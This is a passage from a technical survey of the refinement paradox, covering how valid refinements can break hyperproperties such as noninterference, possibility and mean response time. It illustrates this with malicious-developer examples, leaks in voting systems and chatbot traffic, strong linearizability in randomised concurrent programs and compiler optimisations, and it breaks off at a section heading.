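By contrast, a violation of generalized noninterference means that some combination of secret and output is missing, so adding executions can always repair it. An observer who has seen secret 0 with output 0 and secret 1 with output 1 cannot prove a leak, because the missing combinations might appear in later runs. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this holds for a family of policies that require certain combinations of events to be possible. Observing a finite number of runs therefore can never refute such a policy, unless the tester also knows which runs are impossible.

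### Response times

None of these arguments depends on secrets. Suppose a specification lets a database answer a query either from memory, which takes 0.2 seconds, or from disk, which takes 1.6 seconds. Each execution consists of one query, and the customer's contract requires a mean response time over all executions of at most 1 second. If half the executions use memory, the mean is

(0.2 + 1.6) ÷ 2 = 0.9 seconds,

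and the database meets the contract.

An implementer then omits the memory cache. The result is a valid refinement, because the specification always permitted an answer from disk. But the mean response time is now 1.6 seconds, which violates the contract. If the contract had instead required every response to take at most 2 seconds, the refined database would still meet it, since a limit on each execution is a trace property.

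Removing only some of the fast executions can still raise the mean above 1 second. If a fraction p of the executions use the disk, the mean is 0.2 + 1.4p seconds, which exceeds 1 second when p is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. A refinement can also lower the mean by removing slow executions.

Like the measure of leakage, these figures depend on how often each execution occurs, which a set of traces does not include. Naumann and Ngo suggest weighting the executions by how likely the different requests are. Clarkson and Schneider add that an infinite set of response times may not have a mean. They say the same difficulty can affect other common contract terms, such as the percentage of requests answered within a fixed time and the percentage of time a service is available.

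One solution is to replace the mean over all executions with the mean within each one. According to McLean, Abadi and Lamport knew that an average over all executions was not a trace property, but they do not seem to have considered this a serious problem, because an average over a long series of events within a single execution is a good approximation. This is reasonable for a database that answers millions of queries in one execution. A specification that required this would exclude any execution that used the disk for almost every query, so an implementer could no longer leave out the cache. But it is stricter than the original contract, because a service with a few very slow executions might violate it despite an excellent overall mean.

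McLean doubted that approximations as convenient as this existed for other requirements. In one of his examples, a system takes a set of integers from each user and returns them in some order. Confidentiality may require that high-level input not affect the order that low-level users see. The owner may also want integrity, so that low-level input cannot affect the order that high-level users see, and availability, so that low-level users cannot cause delays for high-level ones. McLean formulates all three as requirements that certain combinations of events remain possible, so an implementer who removes the wrong combination can break any of them. For availability, for example, any delay that a high-level user may experience must also be possible whatever the low-level users do.

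### Outcomes that must remain possible

Some properties require only that an outcome remain possible. Suppose a tax office's specification allows its software to select or not select any tax return for an audit, and the office wants every taxpayer to face some possibility of an audit. A program that never selects returns below a certain income is a valid refinement, because the specification permits each decision not to select. But taxpayers below that income no longer face a possible audit, and those who learn about the rule can cheat safely.

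*Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) studies a stronger requirement of this type, that a condition is always possible, meaning that from any point in any execution, some continuation eventually makes it true. In its example, two variables, x and y, start at 0. Each step raises or lowers x by 1 or, if x is 0, may raise or lower y by 1 instead. The only other rule is that the system never stops. It is always possible for y to reach 17, because the system can first bring x back to 0 and then move y to 17. But a refinement that increases x at every step also follows these rules, and in it y stays at 0 forever.

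The usual logics for single executions cannot express that something is always possible. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) explains why possibility is not a trace property. An execution in which x never becomes 0 does not show whether x could become 0 in another execution.

The practical importance of this is debatable. Lamport argues in the book that knowing something might happen has almost no practical use without knowing how probable it is. The tax example partly supports this, because a one-in-a-billion chance of an audit would deter nobody. But the office still needs audits to be possible, and refinement can remove that possibility.

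Lamport is interested in possibility as a way to check whether a mathematical model describes the right system. For instance, a user can always press a key, so a model in which key presses become impossible is a bad model. For a real keyboard, Lamport considers two trace properties more informative, and both survive refinement: no letter appears on the screen unless someone has typed it, and every typed letter eventually appears.

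Lamport describes a simple check for cases where possibility does matter. The engineer uses a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach, to test the claim that the desired outcome never occurs. If the model checker finds a counterexample, the outcome is possible. For example, if an algorithm should let only one process at a time use a resource, the engineer should also check that a process can use it at all, since a program that does nothing would satisfy the one-at-a-time rule. The engineer must repeat the check after refinement, because a programmer may have removed the execution that served as the counterexample.

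## What is lost when refinement adds detail

The proof that refinement preserves every trace property P takes one line, C ⊆ A ⊆ P, but it assumes that the traces of the concrete system C and the abstract system A record the same things. They rarely do, because a running program takes time, passes through intermediate states and draws power, and most specifications leave all of this out. An engineer must strip the extra detail from the concrete executions before comparing the two systems. A property may then hold for the stripped executions and fail for the real ones, even if it is subset-closed, meaning that it still holds when executions are removed.

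Clark, Stepney and Chivers (2005), in *Breaking the Model*, call the step that strips away added detail "finalisation" and compare it to a pair of glasses. Suppose a specification returns a set of names and the program returns a list. An observer wearing the glasses sees only which names are on the list, and on that view the program is correct, but without the glasses the observer also sees their order. The designer of a safe may likewise assume that a thief can learn only whether the door opens, when a safecracker with a stethoscope can also hear the tumblers. Designers cannot avoid the problem by forbidding extra detail, because real devices output electrical signals over time, not abstract sets.

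### Both doors of an airlock

Jaeger and Hardin specify an airlock in B with the invariant that its two doors are never both open. The operation that opens door 1 does so only if door 2 is locked. A malicious developer refines it as follows.

| Step | Door 1 | Door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | locked | locked |
| Open door 1 | open | locked |
| If a secret condition holds, open door 2 | open | open |
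| Wait | open | open |
| Lock door 2 | open | locked |

Tests don't trigger the trap because it depends on a secret condition. B's proof obligations concern the states before and after each operation, and the final state here is the one the specification requires, so the refinement is valid. B guarantees a proven invariant only between operations, though someone who doesn't know the method well could easily assume it always holds.

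"The doors are never both open" is a trace property, so removing choices cannot break it. But instead of removing choices, the developer has inserted new states into a step that the specification treats as indivisible.

Abadi and Lamport's definition of refinement would reject the booby-trapped airlock if the positions of the doors are visible. Their definition also allows an implementation to take extra steps, but only if those steps leave the visible part of the state unchanged. With visible doors, the airlock has a trace that the specification forbids. B treats the doors as internal variables, which a user can observe only through the outputs of operations. This is reasonable for a variable in a computer's memory, but a person standing in the airlock can see the doors directly.

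Interruptions make matters worse. Clark and colleagues point out that stopping a system partway through an operation can leave it in a state unreachable in the abstract model. For example, if the power fails during the wait, both doors stay open.

### Calls that the specification does not cover

The malicious version of Jaeger and Hardin's file manager plants a confidential file when someone asks for a missing one. The system also keeps a count of its files, and an invariant requires that count to be correct. For example, a user might ask to read a fourth file when the system has only three.

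| Step | Files | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 3 | 3 |
| Create a new file and copy the secret into it | 4 | 3 |
| Give read access to an invented user | 4 | 3 |
| Return the usual empty result | 4 | 3 |

The count is now wrong, which helps to hide the file. The refinement is still valid because, in B, an operation must preserve the invariant only when its precondition holds, and the precondition for reading is that the file exists. The developer could return anything in that case, but the usual empty result attracts less attention.

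This problem does not arise inside a B development, because the programmer has to prove that every call from one B component to another meets the precondition. It can arise when the input comes from a user typing a file name or from a program written in another language, because no one has proved that such input meets the precondition.

Jaeger and Hardin show the same gap in Coq, a proof assistant that can also turn proved definitions into runnable programs. Their function returns the first element of a list, and its specification leaves the result for an empty list open. A stricter version requires a proof that the list is not empty as an extra argument, which looks much safer because nobody can construct such a proof for an empty list. But Coq discards proofs when it produces a runnable program, because a computer cannot execute them. Both versions can therefore end up as the same code,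 which returns a secret when it receives an empty list.

Refinement can also remove the distinction between types. Jaeger and Hardin summarise a flaw that Clulow described in PKCS#11, an interface for devices that hold cryptographic keys. The device never shows a key to its owner, but it can encrypt key K under another key W and export the result, so that a second device can import it. It can also decrypt messages encrypted under W. If a model gives encrypted keys and encrypted messages different types, one can prove that no sequence of calls reveals K. In the real device the two are indistinguishable, so the owner can export K under W and obtain K by having the device decrypt the result as a message.

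Preconditions, at least, have a simple remedy. The designer replaces "this operation assumes that the file exists" with "if the file exists, do this, and otherwise do nothing". The specification then defines the result when the file is missing, and refinement has to preserve that result. However, this adds a check that is redundant whenever the caller has already made sure that the file exists.

### Truth values with room to spare

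Changing how data is represented can create a place to store secret information, even if every call is proper. Jaeger and Hardin specify Booleans in Coq as an abstract type with two constants, true and false. The specification includes an equivalence under which the constants differ and every value is equivalent to one of them. It also includes a function, fnc, from Booleans to Booleans.

The obvious implementation of truth values has two values. A more contrived one uses the natural numbers, with even numbers representing false and odd numbers representing true. It meets every requirement and lets fnc behave in four different ways.

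| Number passed to fnc | Stands for | Result stands for | fnc acts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | false or true | false in both cases | "always false" |
| 2 or 3 | false or true | true in both cases | "always true" |
| 4 or 5 | false or true | false or true | "leave unchanged" |
| 6 or 7 | false or true | true or false | "not" |

The numbers 0, 2, 4 and 6 all represent false, but fnc maps two of them to false and two to true. The part of the number that the specification ignores determines which function fnc computes.

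That part can be as large as the developer likes. To store the private key 13 alongside a truth value, a program could use 26 for false and 27 for true. Anyone who sees the raw number can halve it, round down and get 13.

A careful designer would require equivalent inputs to give equivalent outputs. This rules out the devious fnc, which treats the equivalent inputs 0 and 2 differently, but it still permits storing the key, because an fnc can meet the requirement while carrying the hidden part along unused. The values 1 and 27 are the same in the terms of the specification, so no requirement written in those terms can allow one and forbid the other.

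Jaeger and Hardin chose Coq for this example because it has no built-in notion of refinement. The paradox therefore does not depend on using a method such as B.

### A leak that moves from order to timing

In Jaeger and Hardin's login manager, the order of the account list reveals whether the administrator's password is smaller than a value the developer controls. The natural repair is to use a fixed order.

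A specification can leave the implementer no choice, for example by requiring output in ascending order. Jaeger and Hardin consider such complete specifications an impractical way to protect secrets. Most specification languages cannot express the requirement that a specification be complete, and changing the data representation can make a complete specification incomplete. For example, an operation that returns a set has exactly one correct answer, but Kammüller (2021), in *Dependability Engineering in Isabelle*, points out that representing the set as a list forces a choice of order and of whether members may repeat. Refinement can therefore create choices that the abstract system did not have, and each can be used to hide information.

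Jaeger and Hardin's other repair leaves the developer more freedom. The specification declares a fixed function from sets of accounts to lists, and the listing operation must return this function's result for the current accounts. The developer may choose any ordering but must use it every time. Two calls with the same accounts now return the same list, so the developer can no longer use the order to answer questions about the password.

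The malicious developer then moves the leak to the program's timing and intermediate output. The new version first writes an encoded copy of the password into the output variable. It then makes the same comparison, waits 10 units of time if the password is smaller than the chosen value and 20 otherwise, and returns the correct list, which overwrites the encoded password. B allows all of this because only the final output has to match.

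| What the specification fixes | Where the password can still leak |
|---|---|
| Members of the list | order, timing, temporary output |
| Members and order | timing, temporary output |
| Members, order and timing | temporary output |

The attack is as fast as before, though the developer now has to measure time. Yet the repaired listing operation satisfies observational determinism, because the same accounts always produce the same list. That property is subset-closed, and it still holds for the lists that the malicious program returns.

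Each repair adds one observable quantity to the specification and leaves the implementer free to vary the rest. One repair can interfere with another. Clark and colleagues suggest that a system could randomise or sort a list to hide a revealing order, but add that the designer would then have to consider the effect on timing. A compiler can also reintroduce a timing difference that the programmer removed.

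McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, found this problem in commercial chatbots, which usually send their replies a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of the packets, and from these a classifier could often tell whether a user had asked about money laundering. One defence adds text of random length to each packet. On one model, this lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect. McDonald and Bar Or attribute most of the remaining success to timing and cumulative sizes, which per-packet padding does not hide. They thought the padded traffic was probably safe in practice against current attacks, but perhaps not against later ones. Sending words in batches and injecting fake packets also reduced the leak but did not remove it.

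Closing many channels at once is better, and Jaeger and Hardin's analysis of dependencies can do this. If the listing code never reads the password, neither the order nor the timing of the list can depend on it. This works for the login manager because listing accounts doesn't require the password, but it is harder when a program has to use the secret. Clark and colleagues describe a directory listing that filters out classified files before showing the rest to an ordinary user. The names that appear may be harmless, but the time the listing takes can depend on how many files it hid. For network traffic, McDonald and Bar Or report that sending packets of equal size at a fixed rate gives strong protection but adds considerable bandwidth use and delay.

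### Restating the property for the concrete system

Lamport and Schneider explain formally why these proofs miss the leaks. If an abstract system displays characters and a concrete one displays pixels, it makes no sense to ask whether a statement about pixels refines a statement about characters until an engineer has said which pixel patterns count as which characters. Lamport and Schneider call refinement under such a correspondence "interface refinement."

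In the simplest case the correspondence is a function g, which turns the concrete variables w into abstract ones. A concrete system S refines an abstract system P under g if translating any execution of S gives an execution of P:

S(w) ⇒ P(g(w)).

If P satisfies a requirement on every pair of its executions, such as observational determinism, then the translations of any two executions of S also meet it, because they are executions of P. By the same argument, every requirement built only from "for all" quantifiers carries over to S in translated form.

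The translated form concerns only g(w), however, and g may discard exactly what an observer can see. For the login manager, w could consist of the list and the time taken to produce it, and g would keep only the list:

g(list, time) = list.

The malicious program satisfies the translated requirement, that the same accounts always give the same list, but violates the one the owner needs, that the same accounts always give the same list after the same time. To write the stronger requirement, someone has to know that time is observable and include it. Lamport and Schneider make this point about generalized noninterference, which is useful for security only if the secret and public values together cover all of a system's variables. These values may cover every variable in the abstract system but not after translation. For instance, a program could draw some letters on the screen in a slightly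 darker shade. If g maps both shades to the same letter, each letter can carry one hidden bit.

The correspondence between the abstract and concrete systems can be more complicated than a function. If the abstract system sends messages and the concrete one splits them into packets, no single packet corresponds to a message, and the engineer will probably have to describe the correspondence as a state machine. Requirements that contain "there exists" are harder still, because Lamport and Schneider's conditions for them require, roughly, that the concrete system keep every behaviour of the abstract one, which is much stronger than what ordinary refinement requires.

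Kammüller gives the example of a specification in which a client sends a message to a server over an encrypted channel. The client and server are indivisible, so an eavesdropper can only be between them, where the encryption protects the message. In the implementation, each is a computer that runs many processes, and another process on either computer may be able to read the message before encryption or after decryption. The proof about the channel is still correct, but the requirement has to be restated as "no other process can read the message", which can't be stated in the original specification because it has no processes.

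Kammüller likens this to the familiar practical problem that attacks often come from outside the model. Jaeger and Hardin describe a related assumption in B. To show that an invariant always holds between operations, the programmer proves that every operation preserves it. This proof is enough only if nothing else can change the state, but on a real computer another application may be able to edit the same files.

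### Developers who mean no harm

Most of Jaeger and Hardin's examples involve a malicious developer. Honest developers do not write such programs, which is a fair objection to some of the examples. Nobody is likely to create a hidden file and an invented user by accident, or to open the second door of an airlock and lock it again. The examples show that a specification permits more than an honest developer would normally do.

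But an indifferent developer can use the same freedom without noticing. Suppose the airlock had a single operation that locks door 1 and opens door 2. A program has to do one of these first. If it opens door 2 first, both doors are briefly open, even though the states before and after the operation are correct. A developer who never considers missing files may also let the read operation return whatever the previous call left in memory, which may be part of someone else's file.

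Clark and colleagues mention a real accident of this type in TENEX, an operating system of the 1970s. TENEX checked passwords one character at a time and stopped at the first wrong one, which was a sensible way to save time and didn't change which passwords it accepted. But an attacker could place a guess in memory so that it ran across the boundary between two pages. If the characters on the first page were all correct, the system went on to the second page and caused a page fault, which the attacker could detect. A password of eight lowercase letters has about 209 billion possibilities, but an attacker who can confirm one letter at a time needs at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses.

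Something similar to the account-listing sequence has happened by accident in elections. The Australian Capital Territory publishes individual electronic votes so that outsiders can check the count. In 2018 Ty Wilson-Brown found that its voting system stored and published votes in the order people had cast them. Anyone who had watched the queue at a polling place could work out how some people had voted. Officials promised to shuffle the votes for the 2020 election. Culnane, Conway and colleagues examined the code with Wilson-Brown's help in *Security analysis of the Australian Capital Territory's eVACS* (2024). The system gave each vote a random-looking number, sorted the votes by that number, and published the number too.

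The numbers came from a generator whose whole sequence depends on a starting value, or seed. There were about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and Culnane and colleagues had to try only every eighth one. For each seed, they regenerated the sequence and checked whether it contained the published numbers. When it did, the order of those numbers in the sequence was the order of voting. The search took a few minutes on a home computer and recovered the order of almost all the electronic votes from 2020. The repair had moved the leak from the order of the list to the numbers printed beside it. The software's publisher released a corrected version in September 2024.

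Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *DVSorder*, found a similar flaw in ballot scanners used in parts of 21 US states. The scanners added the same constant to an internal number for each ballot, then scrambled the digits by a fixed rule. For example, a simplified scanner that starts at 17, adds 37 each time and keeps the last two digits would number five ballots 17, 54, 91, 28 and 65. The numbers look random, but anyone who knows the rule can put the ballots back in order. Regulators had repeatedly certified at least 11 versions of the affected software. Springer (2026), in *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, used an AI coding agent to recover the order of 1.52 million ballots from Georgia's May 2026 primary. The order alone does not identify voters, but in one small county the agent used voters' check-in times to match most of the 650 early in-person voters to a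 ballot. Brumback (2026), in *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*, reported that security advocates criticised Georgia officials for not fixing the flaw before the November elections, while officials said they had taken steps to address the potential harm.

None of these election systems had a refinement proof, so they do not show that a proof tool would have approved a leak. But the flawed numbering would have satisfied a specification that required only a different number on each ballot. In a comment on Springer's article, David Jefferson attributed the weak generator to ignorance rather than malice and noted that routine testing would never catch it because it causes no errors.

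Jefferson's remedy resembles Jaeger and Hardin's fixed function. Officials would sort the ballots by the votes on them, so that the published order depended only on their contents. That would protect the published order, as long as no revealing number remained beside each ballot. But the scanners also kept other records. In 2021, a third party openly distributed a copy of the memory cards from one county's scanners. Crimmins and colleagues obtained the copy and found that the cards held the ballots in the order voters had cast them.

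## Concurrent and randomised programs

Jaeger and Hardin's malicious airlock adds intermediate states to an operation that is indivisible in its specification. In a concurrent program, where several processes run at the same time, almost every operation has intermediate states, and other processes can act during them. The standard condition for when this is harmless is called linearizability. It preserves trace properties but not probabilities, so a randomised program that works with an idealised memory may fail with a correct implementation of that memory.

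### Operations that seem to happen at once

Concurrent processes communicate through shared objects, such as a queue or a register (a storage cell that processes can read and write). Programmers find it easiest to reason about atomic objects, whose operations happen instantly and therefore in a definite order, but real operations take time and can overlap. An implementation is linearizable if, in every execution, one can assign each operation an instant between its start and its end so that an atomic object performing the operations at those instants would give the same results. Suppose a linearizable register holds 5, and one process reads it while another is writing 7. The read may return 5 or 7, because it may count as happening before or after the write. A read that starts after the write has finished must return 7.

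Linearizability is a form of refinement. Attiya and Enea (2019), in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, build on an earlier result that an object O₁ is linearizable with respect to an atomic object O₂ exactly when

traces(P with O₁) ⊆ traces(P with O₂)

for every program P, where the traces record what the program does and leave out the object's internal steps. A trace property that a program has with the atomic object therefore also holds with the implementation. If a booking program never sells a seat twice with atomic registers, it never does so with linearizable ones.

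### A scheduler that waits for the coin

Some concurrent programs flip coins, because randomness lets processes solve problems that no deterministic program can solve. The guarantees of these programs are probabilistic, and they should hold whatever order the processes run in. Theorists therefore assume that a strong adversary chooses which process takes the next step. The adversary sees each coin flip as soon as it happens but cannot predict later flips.

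*Blunting an Adversary Against Randomized Concurrent Programs with Linearizable Implementations* (Attiya, Enea and Welch, 2021) gives an example with three processes and two registers, R and C. R starts empty.

- Process 0 writes 0 to R.
- Process 1 writes 1 to R, then flips a fair coin and writes the result, 0 or 1, to C.
- Process 2 reads R twice and then reads C. If the first value from R equals the coin and the second is the opposite, it loops forever. Otherwise it stops.

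To make process 2 loop, the adversary must have it read 0 then 1 if the coin is 0, and 1 then 0 if the coin is 1.

With atomic registers, process 2 stops with probability at least 1/2. Process 1 writes 1 to R before it flips the coin. If process 0 writes to R before process 1 does, process 2 can never read 1 and then 0, so the adversary fails if the coin is 1. If process 0 writes after process 1, process 2 can never read 0 and then 1, so the adversary fails if the coin is 0.

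ABD, a linearizable algorithm named after its inventors' initials, can replace the atomic registers. It keeps timestamped copies of each register on several computers, so that the register survives some crashes. To write, a process asks every computer for its timestamp, waits for replies from a majority, chooses a timestamp higher than any it received, and sends it out with the new value. To read, a process also waits for replies from a majority, then takes the value with the highest timestamp. If two writes choose the same timestamp, the write by the process with the higher identifier counts as later.

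In this program each process holds one copy, so two replies are a majority. The adversary lets process 0 begin its write and process 2 begin its first read, and gives each one reply from a copy that is still empty. Both need one more reply. Process 1 then completes its write with timestamp 1, without updating process 2's copy, and flips the coin. The adversary waits until after the flip to decide which reply to deliver next.

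| | Coin is 0 | Coin is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second reply to process 0 | from process 2, whose copy is empty | from process 1, whose copy holds 1 |
| Process 0's timestamp | 1, so its write counts as earlier than process 1's | 2, so its write counts as later |
| First read by process 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second read by process 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Result | loops forever | loops forever |

The probability of stopping falls from at least 1/2 to 0. Linearizability allows this because it applies to one execution at a time, and either column could occur with an atomic register. But with an atomic register, no adversary can keep both columns available until the coin lands.

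In the earlier examples, refinement broke a property by removing executions. Here it need not remove any, because Attiya and colleagues show that the program has the same possible outcomes with either register. ABD only lets the adversary postpone a choice until it has more information.

This problem goes back to *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation* (Golab, Higham and Woelfel, 2011). One of the paper's examples works even with a schedule fixed in advance, which matters because few real schedulers respond to coin flips. In this example, a register initially holds 1. One process writes 2 and then writes either 0 or 2 with equal probability, while another process reads the register once. If the register is atomic, the average value read is at least 1 under every schedule.

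Their linearizable register is a row of bits whose value is the position of the first 1. A reader scans upwards until it finds a 1, then scans back down in case a lower 1 has appeared. Suppose the reader finds the 1 at position 1 and pauses while the other process performs both writes. If the final value is 0, the reader finds the new bit on the way down and returns 0. If the final value is 2, it finds nothing lower and returns the old value, 1. The average is now 1/2.

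### Settling the order as it happens

Golab and colleagues' remedy is strong linearizability. It requires a function f that turns every execution e into an ordered list of operations, such that

if e is the beginning of e′, then f(e) is the beginning of f(e′).

As the execution continues, operations may join the end of the list, but nobody may insert one earlier or change the order.

ABD fails this test. When process 1 flips the coin, its write is complete, so the list must already contain that write. If the coin is 0, the final order is write 0, read 0, write 1, read 1. If the coin is 1, the order is write 1, read 1, write 0, read 0. These lists start with different operations, so no non-empty list can be a prefix of both.

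Golab and colleagues proved that a strong adversary gains nothing when strongly linearizable objects replace atomic ones, and that in general no weaker condition ensures this. They also showed that no comparable condition exists for a weaker adversary that cannot intervene between a coin flip and the same process's next operation on a shared object. They therefore advise designers to write algorithms that withstand a strong adversary.

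The same delay can reveal secrets. In an example from Attiya and Enea, two threads each push 0 or 1 onto a shared stack and then pop a number, while a third thread reads a secret bit. With an atomic stack, no scheduler can ensure that a popped number equals the secret. With a published linearizable stack, the scheduler can pause both pops halfway, wait until the secret is read, and then resume them in the order that makes the first thread's number match the secret.

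### Refinement without knowledge of the future

To cover both kinds of failure, Attiya and Enea define strong observational refinement. A deterministic scheduler settles every choice inside the object, and leaves open only the program's own events, such as coin flips. O₁ strongly observationally refines O₂ if, for every program P and every such scheduler S₁ for O₁, there is a scheduler S₂ for O₂ with

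traces(P with O₁ under S₁) = traces(P with O₂ under S₂).

The two sets must be equal, whereas ordinary refinement only requires inclusion and so protects only subset-closed hyperproperties. With equality, any requirement on the set that holds under every scheduler for O₂ also holds under every scheduler for O₁. ABD's adversary produces exactly two executions, one for each result of the coin, and process 2 loops in both. ABD fails the condition because no scheduler for an atomic register produces that pair.

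Attiya and Enea proved that strong observational refinement is equivalent to the existence of a forward simulation. A forward simulation relates states of the concrete object to states of the abstract one, including their initial states. Whenever the concrete object takes a step from a related pair of states, the abstract object must be able to reach a related state again in zero or more steps, with the same calls and returns. The abstract object's moves can therefore depend only on what has happened so far. Ordinary refinement proofs may also use variables that anticipate future choices, as in Abadi and Lamport's method. A proof for the ABD example must anticipate the future in this way, because whether process 0's write belongs before or after process 1's depends on a message that arrives after the coin flip.

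One direction of the equivalence is easy. Given a forward simulation, the scheduler S₂ can follow S₁ step by step, answering each concrete move with the matching abstract ones, and it never needs a coin result before the coin lands. For the other direction, Attiya and Enea construct a program that announces, before each step of the concrete object, every sequence of calls and returns that will still be possible after that step. An abstract scheduler has to reproduce these announcements knowing only the past, and they derive a forward simulation from the scheduler's moves.

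Their proof covers only finite executions. Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) found a counterexample among infinite ones in *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation*. Two threads each try to add a number to a shared counter. A thread reads the counter and then tries to store the sum, but the store fails if the other thread has read the counter in the meantime. A scheduler can alternate the threads so that every store fails and neither thread ever finishes, whereas with an atomic counter both finish. A forward simulation still exists, because the abstract counter can match every failed attempt by doing nothing. Dongol, Schellhorn and Wehrheim (2022) restored the equivalence in *Weak Progressive Forward Simulation is Necessary and Sufficient for Strong Observational Refinement* by adding the condition that the abstract object may do nothing forever only if it could also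 take internal steps forever.

### Where strong linearizability is out of reach

Many processors have a compare-and-swap instruction, which changes a memory cell only if the cell still holds an expected value. Programmers can use it to build a strongly linearizable version of any object. But *Impossibility Results for Strong Linearizability* (Attiya and colleagues, 2025) describes the instruction as resource-intensive and hardware-dependent, and proves that weaker instructions often aren't enough.

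One of its proofs concerns a queue shared by at least four processes. Three of them each add their own number to an empty queue, and the fourth later removes one. Strong linearizability fixes which number is at the front as soon as any addition is complete. Before that, there must be a point where the front number depends on whether process A or process B takes the next step. But instructions such as read, write, swap and fetch-and-add either have the same effect in both orders or overwrite each other. The remaining two processes therefore sometimes can't distinguish the two orders and would remove the same number in both cases, which contradicts the front number being different. The proof assumes lock-freedom, which means that some operation always finishes eventually. Ordinary linearizable queues can be lock-free using the same instructions.

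An object with a looser specification can be easier to implement. *Strong Linearizability without Compare&Swap* (2024) presents a lock-free, strongly linearizable bag that needs only registers and a simple test-and-set instruction. A bag may return its items in any order, so the processes need not agree on which item is at the front. If the bag has a fixed capacity b and more than 2b processes share it, such an implementation is again impossible.

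Less is possible when computers communicate by messages and may crash. Attiya, Enea and Welch (2021) proved in *Impossibility of Strongly-Linearizable Message-Passing Objects via Simulation by Single-Writer Registers* that registers with several writers, counters, and snapshots (which return the contents of a whole array at once) cannot be strongly linearizable in this setting. Chan, Hadzilacos and colleagues (2021) extended this in *An Impossibility Result on Strong Linearizability in Message-Passing Systems* to a register with a single writer and a single reader, even if at most one process may crash. ABD implements registers in this setting, so no modification can make it strongly linearizable without giving up some of its other guarantees.

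### Weakening the adversary or describing its power

In *Blunting an Adversary*, Attiya and colleagues accept this limit and try to make the postponed choice less useful. Their modified ABD collects replies several times in each operation and then picks one of the results at random. The coin flip can overlap with only one of these rounds in each operation. With two rounds, process 0's write and process 2's first read both use a round that the adversary couldn't adapt to the coin with a probability of at least

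1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

In that case the register behaves like an atomic one, and process 2 stops at least half the time, so the overall probability of stopping is at least 1/8. A closer analysis of this program raises the bound to 3/8. By the simpler argument, ten rounds would guarantee

1/2 × (9/10)² ≈ 0.41,

and the bound approaches 1/2 as the number of rounds grows. The price is an additional exchange of messages for every round. The method also requires operations that begin with a phase that processes can repeat without side effects, which queues and stacks lack.

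Ben Shimon, Lahav and Shoham (2024), in *Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications*, replace the atomic specification and keep the implementation unchanged. If one process writes 1 and then 2 to an atomic register and then flips a coin marked 1 and 2, while another process reads the register once, no scheduler can make the read match the coin more than half the time. But if the register's read operation looks at memory twice and can return either value, a scheduler can let it see 1 and then 2, pause it until the coin is flipped, and have it return the matching value every time.

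One of Ben Shimon and colleagues' specifications makes this power explicit. A read collects values for as long as new ones keep appearing, and may then return any of them. This specification suits registers that settle the order of writes as they happen but may place reads later, including single-writer ABD. For several writers, they define decisive linearizability, which allows a late operation to be inserted between earlier ones but never reverses an order already settled. They prove that ABD has a forward simulation to a second specification based on this condition. A programmer can therefore prove a result about probability using this simpler specification and rely on it for ABD. The probability itself doesn't improve, because an adversary can still make process 2 loop every time under the second specification, but the programmer can discover this without analysing ABD's messages.

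### A counter that changes and changes back

An intermediate state can cause harm even in a program that makes no random choices. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an operating system that runs threads on several processors. Thread 1 may send messages to thread 2, thread 2 to thread 3, and thread 3 to thread 1, but no other direct communication is allowed. Each thread can see a counter of attempts to send it a message. The flawed send operation updates the counter before it checks the policy, and undoes the update if the message is forbidden. If thread 2 tries to send a message to thread 1, thread 1 can see the counter change before the operation undoes the update, and so learn of the forbidden attempt.

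| Step taken by thread 2 | Thread 1's counter |
|---|---|
| Before the call | 4 |
| Add 1 to the counter | 5 |
| Check the policy, which forbids the message | 5 |
| Subtract 1 from the counter | 4 |

No message arrives, and the counter returns to its original value. But thread 1, running on another processor, can read the 5 before that and detect that thread 2 tried to send something. Thread 2 could therefore pass on a message one bit at a time by either trying or not trying to send at agreed times.

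Methods for preserving security in sequential systems miss this leak because they compare only the states before and after the whole call. The newer method of transparent trace refinement examines individual steps. If a concrete step changes what some thread can observe, the specification must contain a step that does so too. This is enough when the policy forbids all communication, but not when it allows some. Suppose a faulty check lets thread 1 send a forbidden message directly to thread 3. The method may match this step with a permitted one in which thread 2 sends the message, because both have the same effect on thread 3.

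Sun and colleagues require a closer match, in which each concrete step corresponds either to a particular abstract step by the same thread or to no abstract step. A step with no abstract counterpart must not change what any thread can observe. Related states must also agree on what each thread can distinguish. The proof fails for the early counter update because it has no abstract counterpart but changes what thread 1 can observe. In the corrected operation, a lock hides the message queue while the sender changes it, and only the release of the lock corresponds to the abstract "send".

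Sun and colleagues applied the method to a sealed-bid auction and to the communication system in ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems that keep applications in separate partitions. Two leaks known from the single-core version of ARINC 653 turned out to exist in the multicore version too. In one, a sender learns whether the receiver's queue is full, so the receiver can signal to the sender by emptying the queue or leaving it full, even if the policy doesn't allow it to send anything back. In the other, a program can guess the identifier of another partition's communication port and use it. They added a check on port ownership and let the system silently discard messages when a queue is full, then proved the revised design secure. Discarding messages closes the queue leak but makes communication less reliable, since a sender no longer knows whether its message arrived.

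The security check added little work. For ARINC 653, it took 48 of about 950 lines of proof input, and the whole verification took four weeks. But the method avoids the original refinement paradox by restricting specifications. It rejects a program that prints true or false at random, because a refinement could print a secret bit instead. Its model also leaves out timing and assumes that secrets never influence which thread runs next, so it does not protect against a scheduler like the one that waits for the secret before resuming Attiya and Enea's stack operations.

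## Optimising compilers

Few programmers write refinement proofs, but nearly all use a compiler, which refines programs by translating source code into machine instructions. The source code, read according to the standard for its language, is the specification, and the machine code is the implementation. An optimising compiler looks for the fastest or smallest machine code that the standard permits. Unlike the login manager built by Jaeger and Hardin's malicious developer, the compiler is not designed to leak secrets, but nothing in the standard forbids it from producing code that does.

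*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) describes cases in which an optimisation preserves what a program computes but violates a security guarantee in its source code. The paper covers only correct optimisations, several of which have formal proofs. The proofs cover the state of the program but not the state of the machine that runs it. Language standards often don't specify how much memory a program uses or how long it takes, so an optimisation can change either and still be correct.

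### A key that stays in memory

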